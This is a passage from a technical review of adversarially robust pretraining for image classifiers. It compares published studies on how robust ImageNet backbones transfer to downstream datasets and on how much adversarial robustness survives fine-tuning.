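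By this argument, a large ε could remove needed detail, but real training is less strict than it assumes. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its ImageNet predictions stable on ImageNet images. The backbone's individual outputs can still change, especially on images from a new task.

To test the idea, Salman and colleagues used resolution as a rough proxy for detail. CIFAR images become smooth and blurry when enlarged to ImageNet size, so the team shrank the images of all twelve datasets to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged them again and repeated the transfer. The accuracy curves for the other datasets then looked much like those for CIFAR. On Pets, linear probing of ResNet-50 gave 54.0% accuracy after standard pretraining and 70.2% after robust pretraining at ε = 1, whereas the standard backbone had been 3 points better at full resolution.

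The one-pixel argument explains why a large ε does little harm on blurry images, but not why it raises accuracy by 16 points. Perhaps the standard backbone's features for fine detail become unreliable on images without any. Full fine-tuning would let the network adapt to the blur, and it reduces the gap on shrunken Pets images to 1.4 points.

Salman and colleagues also propose that ImageNet accuracy and robustness both help transfer, but that raising one lowers the other. They trained six further architectures at ε = 3 and compared ImageNet accuracy with accuracy after full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation between the robust models and 79% between standard models of the same architectures. So models with higher ImageNet accuracy still transfer better when ε is fixed. But the relationship was weaker for robust models than for standard ones on Pets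 (72% versus 87%) and Cars (79% versus 91%).

### Small target datasets

At about the same time, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, reached a similar conclusion with a different design. They took four ImageNet ResNet-50s, one with standard training and three with adversarial training (ℓ2 size 3, and ℓ∞ sizes 4/255 and 8/255). They fine-tuned these on random subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, MNIST (handwritten digits), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), retraining the classifier along with the last 0, 1, 3 or 9 blocks of the backbone. With ten subset sizes and an average of 15 seeds, they fine-tuned 14,400 models in total.

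Retraining three blocks generally worked best. The table shows the ℓ2-robust model's accuracy minus the standard model's, in percentage points, for different numbers of training images. The last column comes from single runs.

| Dataset | 400 images | 3,200 images | 25,600 images | All images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 24.7 | 11.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| KMNIST | 19.2 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| MNIST | 6.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
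| CIFAR-10 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.3 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The gains were largest with few training images and on SVHN and KMNIST, which look least like ImageNet. With the full training sets, neither kind of pretraining helped on SVHN, KMNIST or MNIST, where a network trained from scratch did slightly better than the robust model.

All six datasets consist of tiny images, which Utrera and colleagues enlarged. Salman and colleagues also found a large advantage under these conditions, so the 14,400 models provide little evidence about detailed photographs. Utrera and colleagues also fine-tuned every model with a learning rate of 0.1. A rate that suits the robust backbone may be too high for the standard one, and the effect could well be greatest when there are few images.

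They recommend a smaller ε for CIFAR than for other datasets, because CIFAR resembles ImageNet and a large ε would destroy low-level features useful for both. This seems to contradict Salman and colleagues, who found that CIFAR benefits from a larger ε than other datasets.

The two findings are compatible because Utrera and colleagues compare CIFAR with digits, characters and clothing, while Salman and colleagues compare it mostly with detailed photographs. Utrera and colleagues also base their advice on just two models, trained with ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε = 4/255 and 8/255, both large. With 1,600 CIFAR-100 images, these models reached 44.5% and 40.8% accuracy, respectively. On SVHN, the model with the larger ε did better, at 76.8% against 75.2%. Together, the studies suggest that the largest ε can be used for digits, a moderate one for CIFAR and only a small one for detailed photographs.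 Resolution can't be the whole explanation, since SVHN and CIFAR images are the same size.

### Shape, texture and noise

Utrera and colleagues think robust backbones transfer well because they rely more on shape and less on texture. They tested this on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each picture has the texture of an unrelated painting. The standard ResNet-50 classified 11.4% of these images correctly and the robust one 20.1%. After fine-tuning on the stylized images, the accuracies were 36.1% and 64.2%. The robust model also did better on Caltech-101 images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels (83.7% against 79.1%) and on those with the highest frequencies removed (85.3% against 80.7%).

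However, a preference for shape doesn't seem to be enough. Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained models transferred better on every dataset tested than models trained on Stylized ImageNet, which discourages a network from using texture. Shape may still matter in combination with something else.

Utrera and colleagues also estimated which training image most influenced each CIFAR-10 prediction. For the robust model, that image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the standard model. They interpret this as evidence that the robust model learns from examples that look alike to people. The method approximates the effect of giving one training image slightly more weight, and such approximations can be inaccurate for deep networks.

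Utrera and colleagues also pretrained one model on images with random Gaussian noise instead of adversarial perturbations. It transferred better than the standard model on all six datasets, though not as well as the adversarially trained ones. Random noise does not target the non-robust features that an attacker would use, so part of the benefit of robust pretraining may come from a general tolerance of noise and blur.

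### Two contrary results

*Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) had already found that robust pretraining lowers clean accuracy. With linear probing of an ImageNet ResNet-50, the standard backbone reached 90.49% on CIFAR-10 and the robust one 88.33%. On CIFAR-100, the standard backbone reached 72.84% and the robust one 68.88%. Zhang and colleagues fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 and found that robust pretraining lowered clean accuracy on five of seven datasets.

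Perturbation size and architecture explain most of the second result. Zhang and colleagues used one robust ResNet-18 for every dataset, while Salman and colleagues chose the best ε and architecture for each. But the detailed results of Salman and colleagues include ResNet-18 at ε = 5, a size too large for most photographs. The changes from standard to robust pretraining then have the same sign on all five datasets that the two studies share:

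| Dataset, ResNet-18, full fine-tuning | Change in Zhang and colleagues | Change in Salman and colleagues, ε = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Pets | −3.8 | −9.5 |
| Flowers | −5.8 | −4.4 |
| Food | −8.5 | −1.1 |
| Cars | −19.4 | −2.8 |

The large gap on Cars may come from fine-tuning. With standard pretraining and the same architecture, Zhang and colleagues reached 81.3% on Cars, while Salman and colleagues reached 88.1%. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy on Food was also 5 points lower. If their fine-tuning changed the backbone less, their results would depend more on the pretrained features. With linear probing, the losses at ε = 5 are also large, about 14 points on Cars and 12 on Food.

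The result of Shafahi and colleagues is harder to explain, because Salman and colleagues found their largest gains on CIFAR. The choice of norm cannot explain this by itself, although Utrera and colleagues point to it because Shafahi and colleagues trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 5/255, while the best model of Utrera and colleagues used ℓ2. Salman and colleagues also tested ℓ∞-robust ResNet-50s with linear probing, and these beat the standard one on CIFAR-10 by 15 points at limits of both 4/255 and 8/255. The limit Shafahi and colleagues used lies between these two, so its size cannot explain the result either.

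Lower ImageNet accuracy isn't the cause either. The robust model of Shafahi and colleagues scored 59% on ImageNet, while the 8/255 model of Salman and colleagues scored 55% and still reached 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues used a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, but when Utrera and colleagues reduced the attack in training from twenty steps to one, their models transferred only slightly worse.

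### The standard baseline

The remaining factor is the linear probing itself. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues' best standard backbone reached 81.29%, while Shafahi and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 90.49%. The difference is larger when the two backbones have the same architecture. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, provides a third set of figures for supervised ImageNet models, which it uses as baselines, and tunes the linear classifier for each dataset.

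| Linear probing of ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salman and colleagues, ℓ2, ε = 3 | 79.6% | 94.8% | 57.9% | 79.4% |
| Salman and colleagues, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 78.2% | 93.4% | 55.6% | 77.2% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, ℓ∞, ε = 5/255 | 90.5% | 88.3% | 72.8% | 68.9% |
| *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* | 93.6% | – | 78.3% | – |

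The ℓ2-robust ResNet-50's advantage shrinks from 15 points to about 1 on CIFAR-10, and from 21 to about 1 on CIFAR-100, against the SimCLR paper's baselines. Çağatan and colleagues report 91.4% for a supervised ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which also suggests that the original baseline of 80% is low. But Zhang and colleagues got a similarly low 78.5% with a ResNet-18 probe, not far above Salman and colleagues' 75.9% with that architecture.

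The SimCLR paper also probes a standard ResNet-50 with four times the usual width. On all eleven datasets shared with Salman and colleagues, this network matches or beats their best robust result. The margin is negligible on CIFAR-10 (95.7% against 95.5%) but large on Aircraft (63.8% against 44.2%) and Cars (68.8% against 51.4%). The two wide networks differ, and their ImageNet training may have too. Still, margins of 17 to 20 points suggest that the linear classifiers of Salman and colleagues were far from the best available on Aircraft and Cars.

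Salman and colleagues froze the network's weights but not its batch-norm statistics, the running averages it uses to rescale its internal values. They trained on random crops, tried two learning rates and kept the regularization fixed. *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) describes a common procedure that instead freezes the batch-norm statistics and resizes the images without random cropping. The procedure then fits a logistic regression to the backbone's outputs, choosing among 45 regularization strengths on a validation set.

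Any of these choices could hurt the standard backbone more than the robust one. A random crop of a 32-pixel image, enlarged to 224 pixels, can be much blurrier than the test images. If standard features are more sensitive to blur, a classifier trained on the crops will fit the test images badly. The updated batch-norm statistics would also reflect the crops. The two backbones may also produce outputs on different scales, so one learning rate may not suit both. Salman and colleagues have released their models, so it would take little compute to test this by fitting a well-regularized classifier to the stored outputs of both backbones.

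With full fine-tuning, a stronger standard baseline would also shrink the largest gain Salman and colleagues report for robust pretraining from 3 points to about half a point. On CIFAR-100, their best robust model reaches 89.2% and their best standard model 86.2%, but the SimCLR paper's wide standard network reaches 88.7%. Robust pretraining may still give a small advantage on low-resolution images, since CIFAR accuracy rises with ε across all four architectures.

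Tuning doesn't explain every loss of accuracy. When Shafahi and colleagues transferred models between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, robust pretraining lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. The images in both datasets kept their original, equal resolution, so blur didn't put the standard features at a disadvantage. The robust source models were also much less accurate than the standard ones on their own task, at 60% against 79% on CIFAR-100.

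### Image-text models

Newer backbones often come from image-text pretraining. CLIP, the best-known example, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that an image and its caption get similar outputs. It can then classify images without any training on the target data (zero-shot classification) by comparing each image's output with those for phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

Until recently, researchers mostly made such models robust by adversarially fine-tuning an already pretrained CLIP on ImageNet, which greatly reduces clean accuracy on other datasets. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained the image encoder adversarially throughout pretraining, on about a billion captioned web images. The table compares their model, ΔCLIP, with OpenAI's standard CLIP and with FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP. The attack uses the two Auto-PGD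 parts of AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

| Zero-shot accuracy | Standard CLIP | FARE | ΔCLIP | ΔCLIP under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 70.8% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 76.3% | 95.1% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 55.2% | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Cars | 79.4% | 63.8% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| Aircraft | 33.3% | 22.0% | 40.3% | 30.4% |
| Flowers | 78.2% | 58.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
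| Pets | 93.6% | 87.1% | 92.1% | 78.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.4% | 18.2% | 37.8% | 5.0% |

ΔCLIP averages 73.0% on these datasets with ImageNet removed and Caltech-101 and DTD added, compared with 72.7% for standard CLIP and 56.6% for FARE. ΔCLIP also works well inside LLaVA, a system trained to answer questions about pictures by passing an image encoder's output to a language model. On questions that require reading text in an image, where fine detail should matter, LLaVA scored 45.1% with ΔCLIP, 46.1% with the standard encoder and 27.1% with FARE.

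Wang and colleagues' results show that a robust model can reach the accuracy of a good standard one, given enough data and computing power. They also conclude that making the model robust reduced clean accuracy little, if at all, but their comparison does not establish this. ΔCLIP is larger than the CLIP models they compare it with and was trained on more images, with an additional captioning objective. Half of its captions were also synthetic, written to describe the pictures in more detail. A standard model with the same size, data and captions would probably be more accurate than ΔCLIP.

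Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, help explain why adversarial fine-tuning does worse. They replaced the layers of a standard CLIP with those of FARE one at a time, starting from the input. Replacing the first layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack on Caltech-256 from 0% to 55.0%, and also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7%. The new first layer acts partly as a low-pass filter, which weakens fine detail. This fits the finding that robust backbones do relatively well on blurry images.

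Replacing deeper layers added little robustness. On Flowers, which was not part of the adversarial fine-tuning, it gradually lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the deep layers adapt to ImageNet and lose what they had learned from the web. On ImageNet, clean accuracy already fell when they replaced the early layers, so filtering out detail also lowers accuracy. A drop in clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning therefore has at least two causes, filtering and overfitting, and only the filtering has to do with non-robust features.

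### Whether transfer needs non-robust features

Many of the gains from robust pretraining don't show whether a downstream task needs non-robust features. Outside CIFAR, the best backbones were trained with an ε of around 0.1 or less. They may well keep nearly all the features that an attack of size 3 could reverse, so their success doesn't show that a task doesn't need those features. Results from full fine-tuning don't show this either, because the network may learn new non-robust features from the target images.

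The most informative results come from frozen backbones with a large ε. With linear probing, the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the well-tuned standard ResNet-50 in the SimCLR paper. High accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to require few of the non-robust features that robust pretraining removes. But robust pretraining doesn't remove all non-robust features. The robust ImageNet model of Shafahi and colleagues fell from 59% to about 27% accuracy when they attacked it with perturbations within the limit used in training, so its correct answers often depended on features that an attacker could still change.

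Accuracy under attack is a more direct check. If a model still classifies an image correctly after a strong attack, its robust features were probably sufficient for that image. On Cars, ΔCLIP classifies 91.7% of test images correctly without an attack and 88.0% under attack. Non-robust features therefore seem necessary for few of these images at most, even though telling 196 car models apart sounds like a task for fine, fragile detail. On CIFAR-100, accuracy drops from 78.1% to 43.8%, so non-robust features could be necessary for many more images. The drop doesn't prove that they are, since a different model might classify the same images robustly.

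The losses on detailed photographs are the best evidence that non-robust features help, but they may instead occur because the robust backbone learned less of everything, since adversarial training at ε = 3 lowers ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 13 points. Comparing models with similar ImageNet accuracy is one way to account for this. The robust ResNet-50 at ε = 1 scores 70.4% on ImageNet, and the standard ResNet-18 scores 69.8%. With linear probing, the robust model is more accurate on six of the ten datasets other than CIFAR, by up to 5 points, and less accurate on four, by up to 3.

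At equal ImageNet accuracy, lacking non-robust features does not generally reduce downstream accuracy. The comparison favours the robust model in one respect, because the robust ResNet-50 passes 2,048 numbers to the linear classifier and the standard ResNet-18 passes only 512. A better control would be a standard ResNet-50 whose training stopped early, at about 70% ImageNet accuracy. If it beat the robust ResNet-50 on Pets and Birdsnap under a well-tuned linear probe, lower ImageNet accuracy could no longer explain the robust model's worse results on those datasets.

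## How much robustness survives ordinary fine-tuning

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, so it would be convenient to do it once, on ImageNet, and then adapt the robust model to each new task by ordinary training on unmodified images. Models adapted this way often have good clean accuracy, but whether they also stay robust depends mostly on how many of the pretrained weights fine-tuning changes.

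### Retraining a robust network block by block

Shafahi and colleagues first tested how much robustness survives fine-tuning when the task stays the same. They started with two Wide ResNets, convolutional networks with broad layers, adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on unmodified images and 45.8% under the PGD-20 attack. The CIFAR-100 network had 59.9% and 22.8%. They divided each network into 17 blocks, reset the last block to random weights and trained only that block on unmodified images from the same dataset. Then they did the same with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on.

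Retraining only the last layers slightly raised robustness, but robustness dropped suddenly as the number of retrained blocks grew. The images and classes were the same as in the adversarial training, so a mismatch between source and target tasks can't explain the drop.

Resetting the blocks may exaggerate the loss, because ordinary fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, kept those weights as the starting point and also changed the task. They moved one robust Wide ResNet from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and another from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, and attacked the results using PGD-100 at 8/255. Clean accuracy kept rising as they fine-tuned more blocks. Robust accuracy rose at first, then fell quickly, and ended up negligible. These are some of the figures for the move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10:

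| Blocks fine-tuned | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-100 | Decline ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last 4 | 83.2% | 25.2% | 70% |
| Last 6 | 86.9% | 25.4% | 71% |
| Last 8 | 90.8% | 18.5% | 80% |

The early rise in robust accuracy probably comes from better clean accuracy rather than more robust features, since a model that gets an ordinary image wrong will nearly always get it wrong under attack too. But from six to eight blocks, clean accuracy improves by 4 points while robust accuracy falls by 7.

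### Why a small gain in accuracy can cost so much robustness

The loss in ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so it gives a network no reason to keep ignoring the fragile ones. The example with 401 features shows how abrupt the result can be. Suppose that robust pretraining has produced a classifier that uses only the single robust feature, with a weight of 1. Fine-tuning on clean data then gradually adds weight to the average of the 400 weak features. Under the same ℓ∞ attack of size 0.2, the accuracies are:

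| Weight on the average of the 400 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| 8 | 93.1% | 45.0% |
| 16 | 97.7% | 14.3% |
| 36 (close to optimal for clean data) | 98.8% | 5.4% |

As the weight increases from 4 to 8, clean accuracy rises by 3 points and robust accuracy falls by 43. At a weight of 8, the attack moves the weighted average from a typical +0.8 times the label to −0.8 times the label, which is just enough to cancel the robust feature after the attack has shrunk it from 1 to 0.8. The weak features themselves don't change in any special way at this weight.

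In a real network, the number of retrained layers limits which fragile features can come back. With a frozen backbone, the fragile features that robust pretraining removed can't return. Retrained late blocks can build new features, but only from the outputs of robust early layers. Retrained early layers take the pixels as input and can pick up almost any pattern in them. Chen and colleagues also attribute the drop to changes in the early layers. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that a robust CLIP encoder gets most of its robustness from its first layers.

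Accuracy under attack doesn't show which features a network uses, and fine-tuning could damage robustness without adding any useful feature. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a robust CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that lost robustness much faster than clean accuracy after pruning and fine-tuning. The same happened with adversarial fine-tuning, so clean training images can't be the whole cause in that case.

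Fixed relabelling would be a good test of whether ordinary fine-tuning brings back useful non-robust features. When the relabelled set is built from a robust classifier, a new network trained on it scores below chance on the true labels. One could fine-tune the robust classifier on clean images, rebuild the set and train another new network on it. A score well above chance would mean that useful non-robust features had returned.

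### Frozen ImageNet backbones

In their most practical experiment, Shafahi and colleagues started with their robust ImageNet ResNet-50, whose accuracy falls from 59% to about 27% under PGD-20 with an ℓ∞ limit of 5/255. They froze the backbone and trained a new linear classifier on unmodified CIFAR images, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. The last column shows results under CW, an attack whose loss compares class scores directly and so avoids the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy.

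| Target and source model | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 90.49% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 88.33% | 22.66% | 26.01% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 72.84% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, robust | 68.88% | 15.21% | 18.34% |

Some robustness transfers without adversarial examples from the target data, though clean accuracy falls by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on CIFAR-100. Adversarially training a ResNet-50 directly on the target data gave about twice as much robustness, with 53.1% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on CIFAR-100.

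Shafahi and colleagues write that the CIFAR-10 model keeps most of the source model's 27% accuracy under attack. This overstates how much robustness transferred, because CIFAR-10 is a much easier task. Under attack, the source model lost 54% of its clean accuracy and the CIFAR-10 model lost 74%, so the transferred model is clearly more fragile proportionally.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of new classes from the effect of a new dataset. They split CIFAR-100 into two halves of 50 classes and adversarially trained a network on one half. They then froze the backbone and trained a new classifier on clean images. The network scored 65.0% clean and 25.2% under PGD-20 on the original half, and 58.5% and 15.9% on the other half. On the unfamiliar classes, it therefore kept 90% of its clean accuracy but only 63% of its robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes a backbone stable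 on its training images, but this stability evidently generalizes less well than the features do.

They also replaced the linear classifier with deeper networks of up to five hidden layers, still on a frozen backbone. This didn't hurt the robustness of the CIFAR-100 model, which suggests it's safe to train many new weights as long as they sit on top of the robust backbone. The deeper networks didn't improve clean accuracy. One hidden layer was enough to fit the training images perfectly, and further layers mostly led to overfitting.

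The same experiment shows that PGD can overstate robustness. With five hidden layers on a standard backbone, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 0% to 6.6%, although the backbone was no more robust. The CW attack brought accuracy back to 0%. The gain under PGD appeared because the deeper classifier had fitted its training data so well that the cross-entropy gradient was vanishing. With the robust backbone, robustness held up under CW too.

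A frozen robust backbone is most useful when target images are scarce. Shafahi and colleagues reduced CIFAR-100 to small numbers of images per class and compared three approaches: adversarial training on the target data alone, fine-tuning the robust ImageNet model on adversarial examples, and training a linear classifier on the frozen robust backbone with clean images. With very few images, the frozen backbone had the best clean and robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust, but the frozen backbone still had higher clean accuracy and took about a third of the computation.

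Learning to resist attacks takes more data than learning to classify, and a frozen robust backbone has already learned to resist them on ImageNet. But robust backbones do unusually well on tiny images like those in CIFAR. The loss of clean accuracy might matter more on small sets of detailed photographs, such as bird species.

### Fine-tuning without forgetting

A frozen backbone limits accuracy, so Shafahi and colleagues looked for a way to fine-tune all the weights and keep the robustness. They adapted *learning without forgetting*, a method for training a network on a second task without losing the first. Write $g_\theta$ for the backbone during fine-tuning, $g_0$ for the original robust backbone and $w$ for the new classifier's weights. Fine-tuning then minimizes

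$$\min_{w,\,\theta}\; L(\theta, w, x, y) + \lambda\,\|g_\theta(x) - g_0(x)\|_2$$

The second term penalizes the backbone for changing its output on the target images. A large $\lambda$ nearly freezes the backbone, while a tiny one allows ordinary full fine-tuning. For the first half of training, only the classifier learns, so that its random initial weights don't disrupt the backbone. The method uses no adversarial examples, and the original outputs $g_0(x)$ only need to be computed once.

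These are results for a robust CIFAR-100 network moved to CIFAR-10, with PGD-20 at 8/255:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| λ = 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| λ = 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| λ = 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| λ = 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Frozen robust backbone | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| Frozen standard backbone | 83.1% | 0.0% |

At λ = 0.005, clean accuracy is 7 points higher than with the frozen robust backbone, with no loss of robustness. Shafahi and colleagues say the method closes the gap to standard pretraining, but they compare it with a frozen standard backbone. Full fine-tuning with almost no penalty reaches 89.1% clean accuracy but leaves hardly any robustness.

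Freezing the early layers seems to work better than the penalty. At about the same clean accuracy, the penalty (λ = 0.001) gave 4.7% robust accuracy, while Chen and colleagues got 25.4% by fine-tuning only the last six blocks. These figures come from different networks, but Chen and colleagues also tried both methods. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-100.

| Source and target | Penalty on all layers | Last six blocks only | *CARTL* |
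| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 85.9% / 6.7% | 92.8% / 17.6% | 94.0% / 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 to GTSRB (traffic signs) | 70.3% / 15.9% | 80.4% / 30.3% | 83.1% / 47.3% |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 94.3% / 4.7% | 94.9% / 11.5% | 94.8% / 21.7% |
| GTSRB to SVHN | 81.8% / 1.1% | 93.9% / 6.1% | 94.1% / 15.3% |

A likely weakness of the penalty is that it uses only unmodified images. A backbone can reproduce the old outputs on those images and still react very differently to slightly perturbed ones. Frozen early layers, in contrast, respond to a perturbation exactly as they did before. The source datasets here are also small, and *BIRD* (2025) argues that the penalty works only when pretraining data is large and diverse. That may be right, but Shafahi and colleagues tested the penalty only on CIFAR.

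The last column adds two changes. During adversarial pretraining, an extra term makes the layers that will stay frozen give similar outputs for a clean image and its adversarial version. During fine-tuning, each trainable weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W_* = \beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The new matrix can't stretch anything by more than β, so the retrained layers can't amplify the small differences that an attack leaves in the frozen layers' output. For eight retrained blocks on CIFAR-10, this second change alone raised robust accuracy from 18.5% to 30.0%, and clean accuracy stayed at 91%.

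Someone who downloads a robust model can use only the second change, because the first requires controlling the pretraining and deciding in advance how many layers will stay frozen.

Chen and colleagues also found that batch-norm layers affect how much robustness survives. The running averages in these layers keep updating during fine-tuning even if every weight in the layer is frozen. In the move from CIFAR-10 to SVHN with six retrained blocks, robust accuracy was 3.9% when the averages in the frozen part kept updating and 9.2% when they didn't. Also freezing the batch-norm weights in the retrained blocks raised it to 11.5%. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. On traffic signs, freezing the averages lowered clean accuracy by nearly 4 points and raised robust accuracy by 2, so it isn't always worth doing.

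### Defences on Pets, Cars and CIFAR-10

All the results so far are for small images, but Zhang and colleagues also compared several defences on photographs, using ResNet-18 and full fine-tuning. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-10. The first row is the undefended control from their main experiment.

| Method | Pets | Cars | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained from scratch | 60.6% / 40.2% | 74.5% / 53.6% | 95.4% / 57.3% |
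| Standard pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning | 89.8% / 15.7% | 81.3% / 18.6% | 95.5% / 1.3% |
| Robust pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning | 86.0% / 75.4% | 61.9% / 45.5% | 95.8% / 66.1% |
| Standard pretraining, adversarial fine-tuning | 40.3% / 31.6% | 70.4% / 44.0% | 80.7% / 74.5% |
| Robust pretraining, adversarial fine-tuning | 71.5% / 64.5% | 65.4% / 59.0% | 90.9% / 86.9% |
| Distillation during fine-tuning | 87.7% / 21.4% | 68.1% / 4.8% | 94.6% / 44.3% |
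| Robust pretraining, steepness penalty | 86.5% / 77.7% | 64.8% / 53.5% | 95.6% / 88.6% |

Going by the third row, robustness survives full fine-tuning very well. On Pets, the model loses only 12% of its clean accuracy under attack. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found almost no robustness left after full fine-tuning.

The size of the attack probably explains most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' perturbation limit, apparently 0.5/255, is a sixteenth of the 8/255 used in the CIFAR experiments. A model can lose most of its resistance to large perturbations and still withstand tiny ones. Zhang and colleagues' smaller learning rate for the backbone would also preserve more of the pretrained weights.

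The attack is too weak to be a good test of these defences. On Cars, the undefended model trained from scratch beats robust pretraining with ordinary fine-tuning in both clean and robust accuracy. It also matches the steepness penalty's robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is 10 points higher. But most of its apparent robustness is an artefact, because AutoAttack at the same limit reduces its accuracy to 3.5%. Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on undefended models, so it's unclear how far the defended models' accuracy would fall.

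The distillation row represents the method of Shafahi and colleagues, perhaps unfairly. Zhang and colleagues list the method as a defence applied only during fine-tuning, which suggests that the source model had standard pretraining. If so, a penalty that preserves the source model's features has little robustness to preserve.

Their own method starts from a robust model and adds the backbone's steepness on the target images to the fine-tuning loss:

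$$\min\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\cdot \mathrm{LL}(g)$$

LL is the local Lipschitzness used to compare ImageNet and Alphabet features, and λ is 500. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same robust model, the penalty raises robust accuracy by 2 points on Pets, 8 on Cars and 23 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rises by 3 points on Cars and changes little on the other two datasets.

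This is no longer ordinary fine-tuning, however, because computing the steepness requires each training step to search for the perturbation that changes the features most. This search takes about as much compute as adversarial training. Training could also lower the penalty just by shrinking the backbone's outputs, because steepness depends on their scale. The gains on CIFAR-10 suggest that training didn't lower the penalty only in this way.

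### Image corruptions, detection and segmentation

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, measured the share of performance that a model lost under 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow. No attacker chooses these corruptions, so they test non-robust features much less directly, but the question about fine-tuning is the same.

They compared four ImageNet backbones of similar size. Three were ResNet-50s, one with standard training and two that had learned from heavily altered images, with methods called ANT and DeepAug+. The fourth was Swin-T, a small vision transformer without any special robustness training. The downstream tasks were object detection on COCO and segmentation on ADE20K, where a model has to label every pixel. With frozen backbones, the losses were as follows, for detection and then segmentation:

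| Backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 36% / 49% | 44% / 29% | 21% / 17% | 18% / 26% |
| ANT ResNet-50 | 22% / 18% | 39% / 23% | 18% / 13% | 16% / 26% |
| DeepAug+ ResNet-50 | 16% / 20% | 29% / 19% | 15% / 13% | 11% / 19% |
| Swin-T | 18% / 14% | 38% / 24% | 18% / 16% | 10% / 14% |

Both specially trained ResNets pass on robustness here, and DeepAug+ is the best backbone overall for detection. After full fine-tuning, these two ResNets still do better than the standard one, but Swin-T has the smallest losses on both tasks. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but can't remove robustness that comes from the architecture.

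That is plausible, but they fine-tuned Swin-T with its own published settings and the ResNets with different ones, which may explain some of Swin-T's advantage. The comparison also includes only one kind of transformer and one kind of convolutional network.

On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning reversed the order, and the standard ResNet-50 lost the least. Training against corruptions on ImageNet didn't help there, which suggests that some of what it teaches is specific to ImageNet photographs.

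A smaller learning rate should preserve more of the pretrained robustness. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* tests this in its supplement on a ResNet-50 pretrained with another augmentation method, PRIME. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduced the percentage drop in performance from clean to corrupted images from 29.7% to 26.1% on segmentation, but only from 22.3% to 21.8% on detection. Performance on clean images fell on both tasks. On detection, performance on corrupted images fell too, so the smaller percentage drop was no advantage there.

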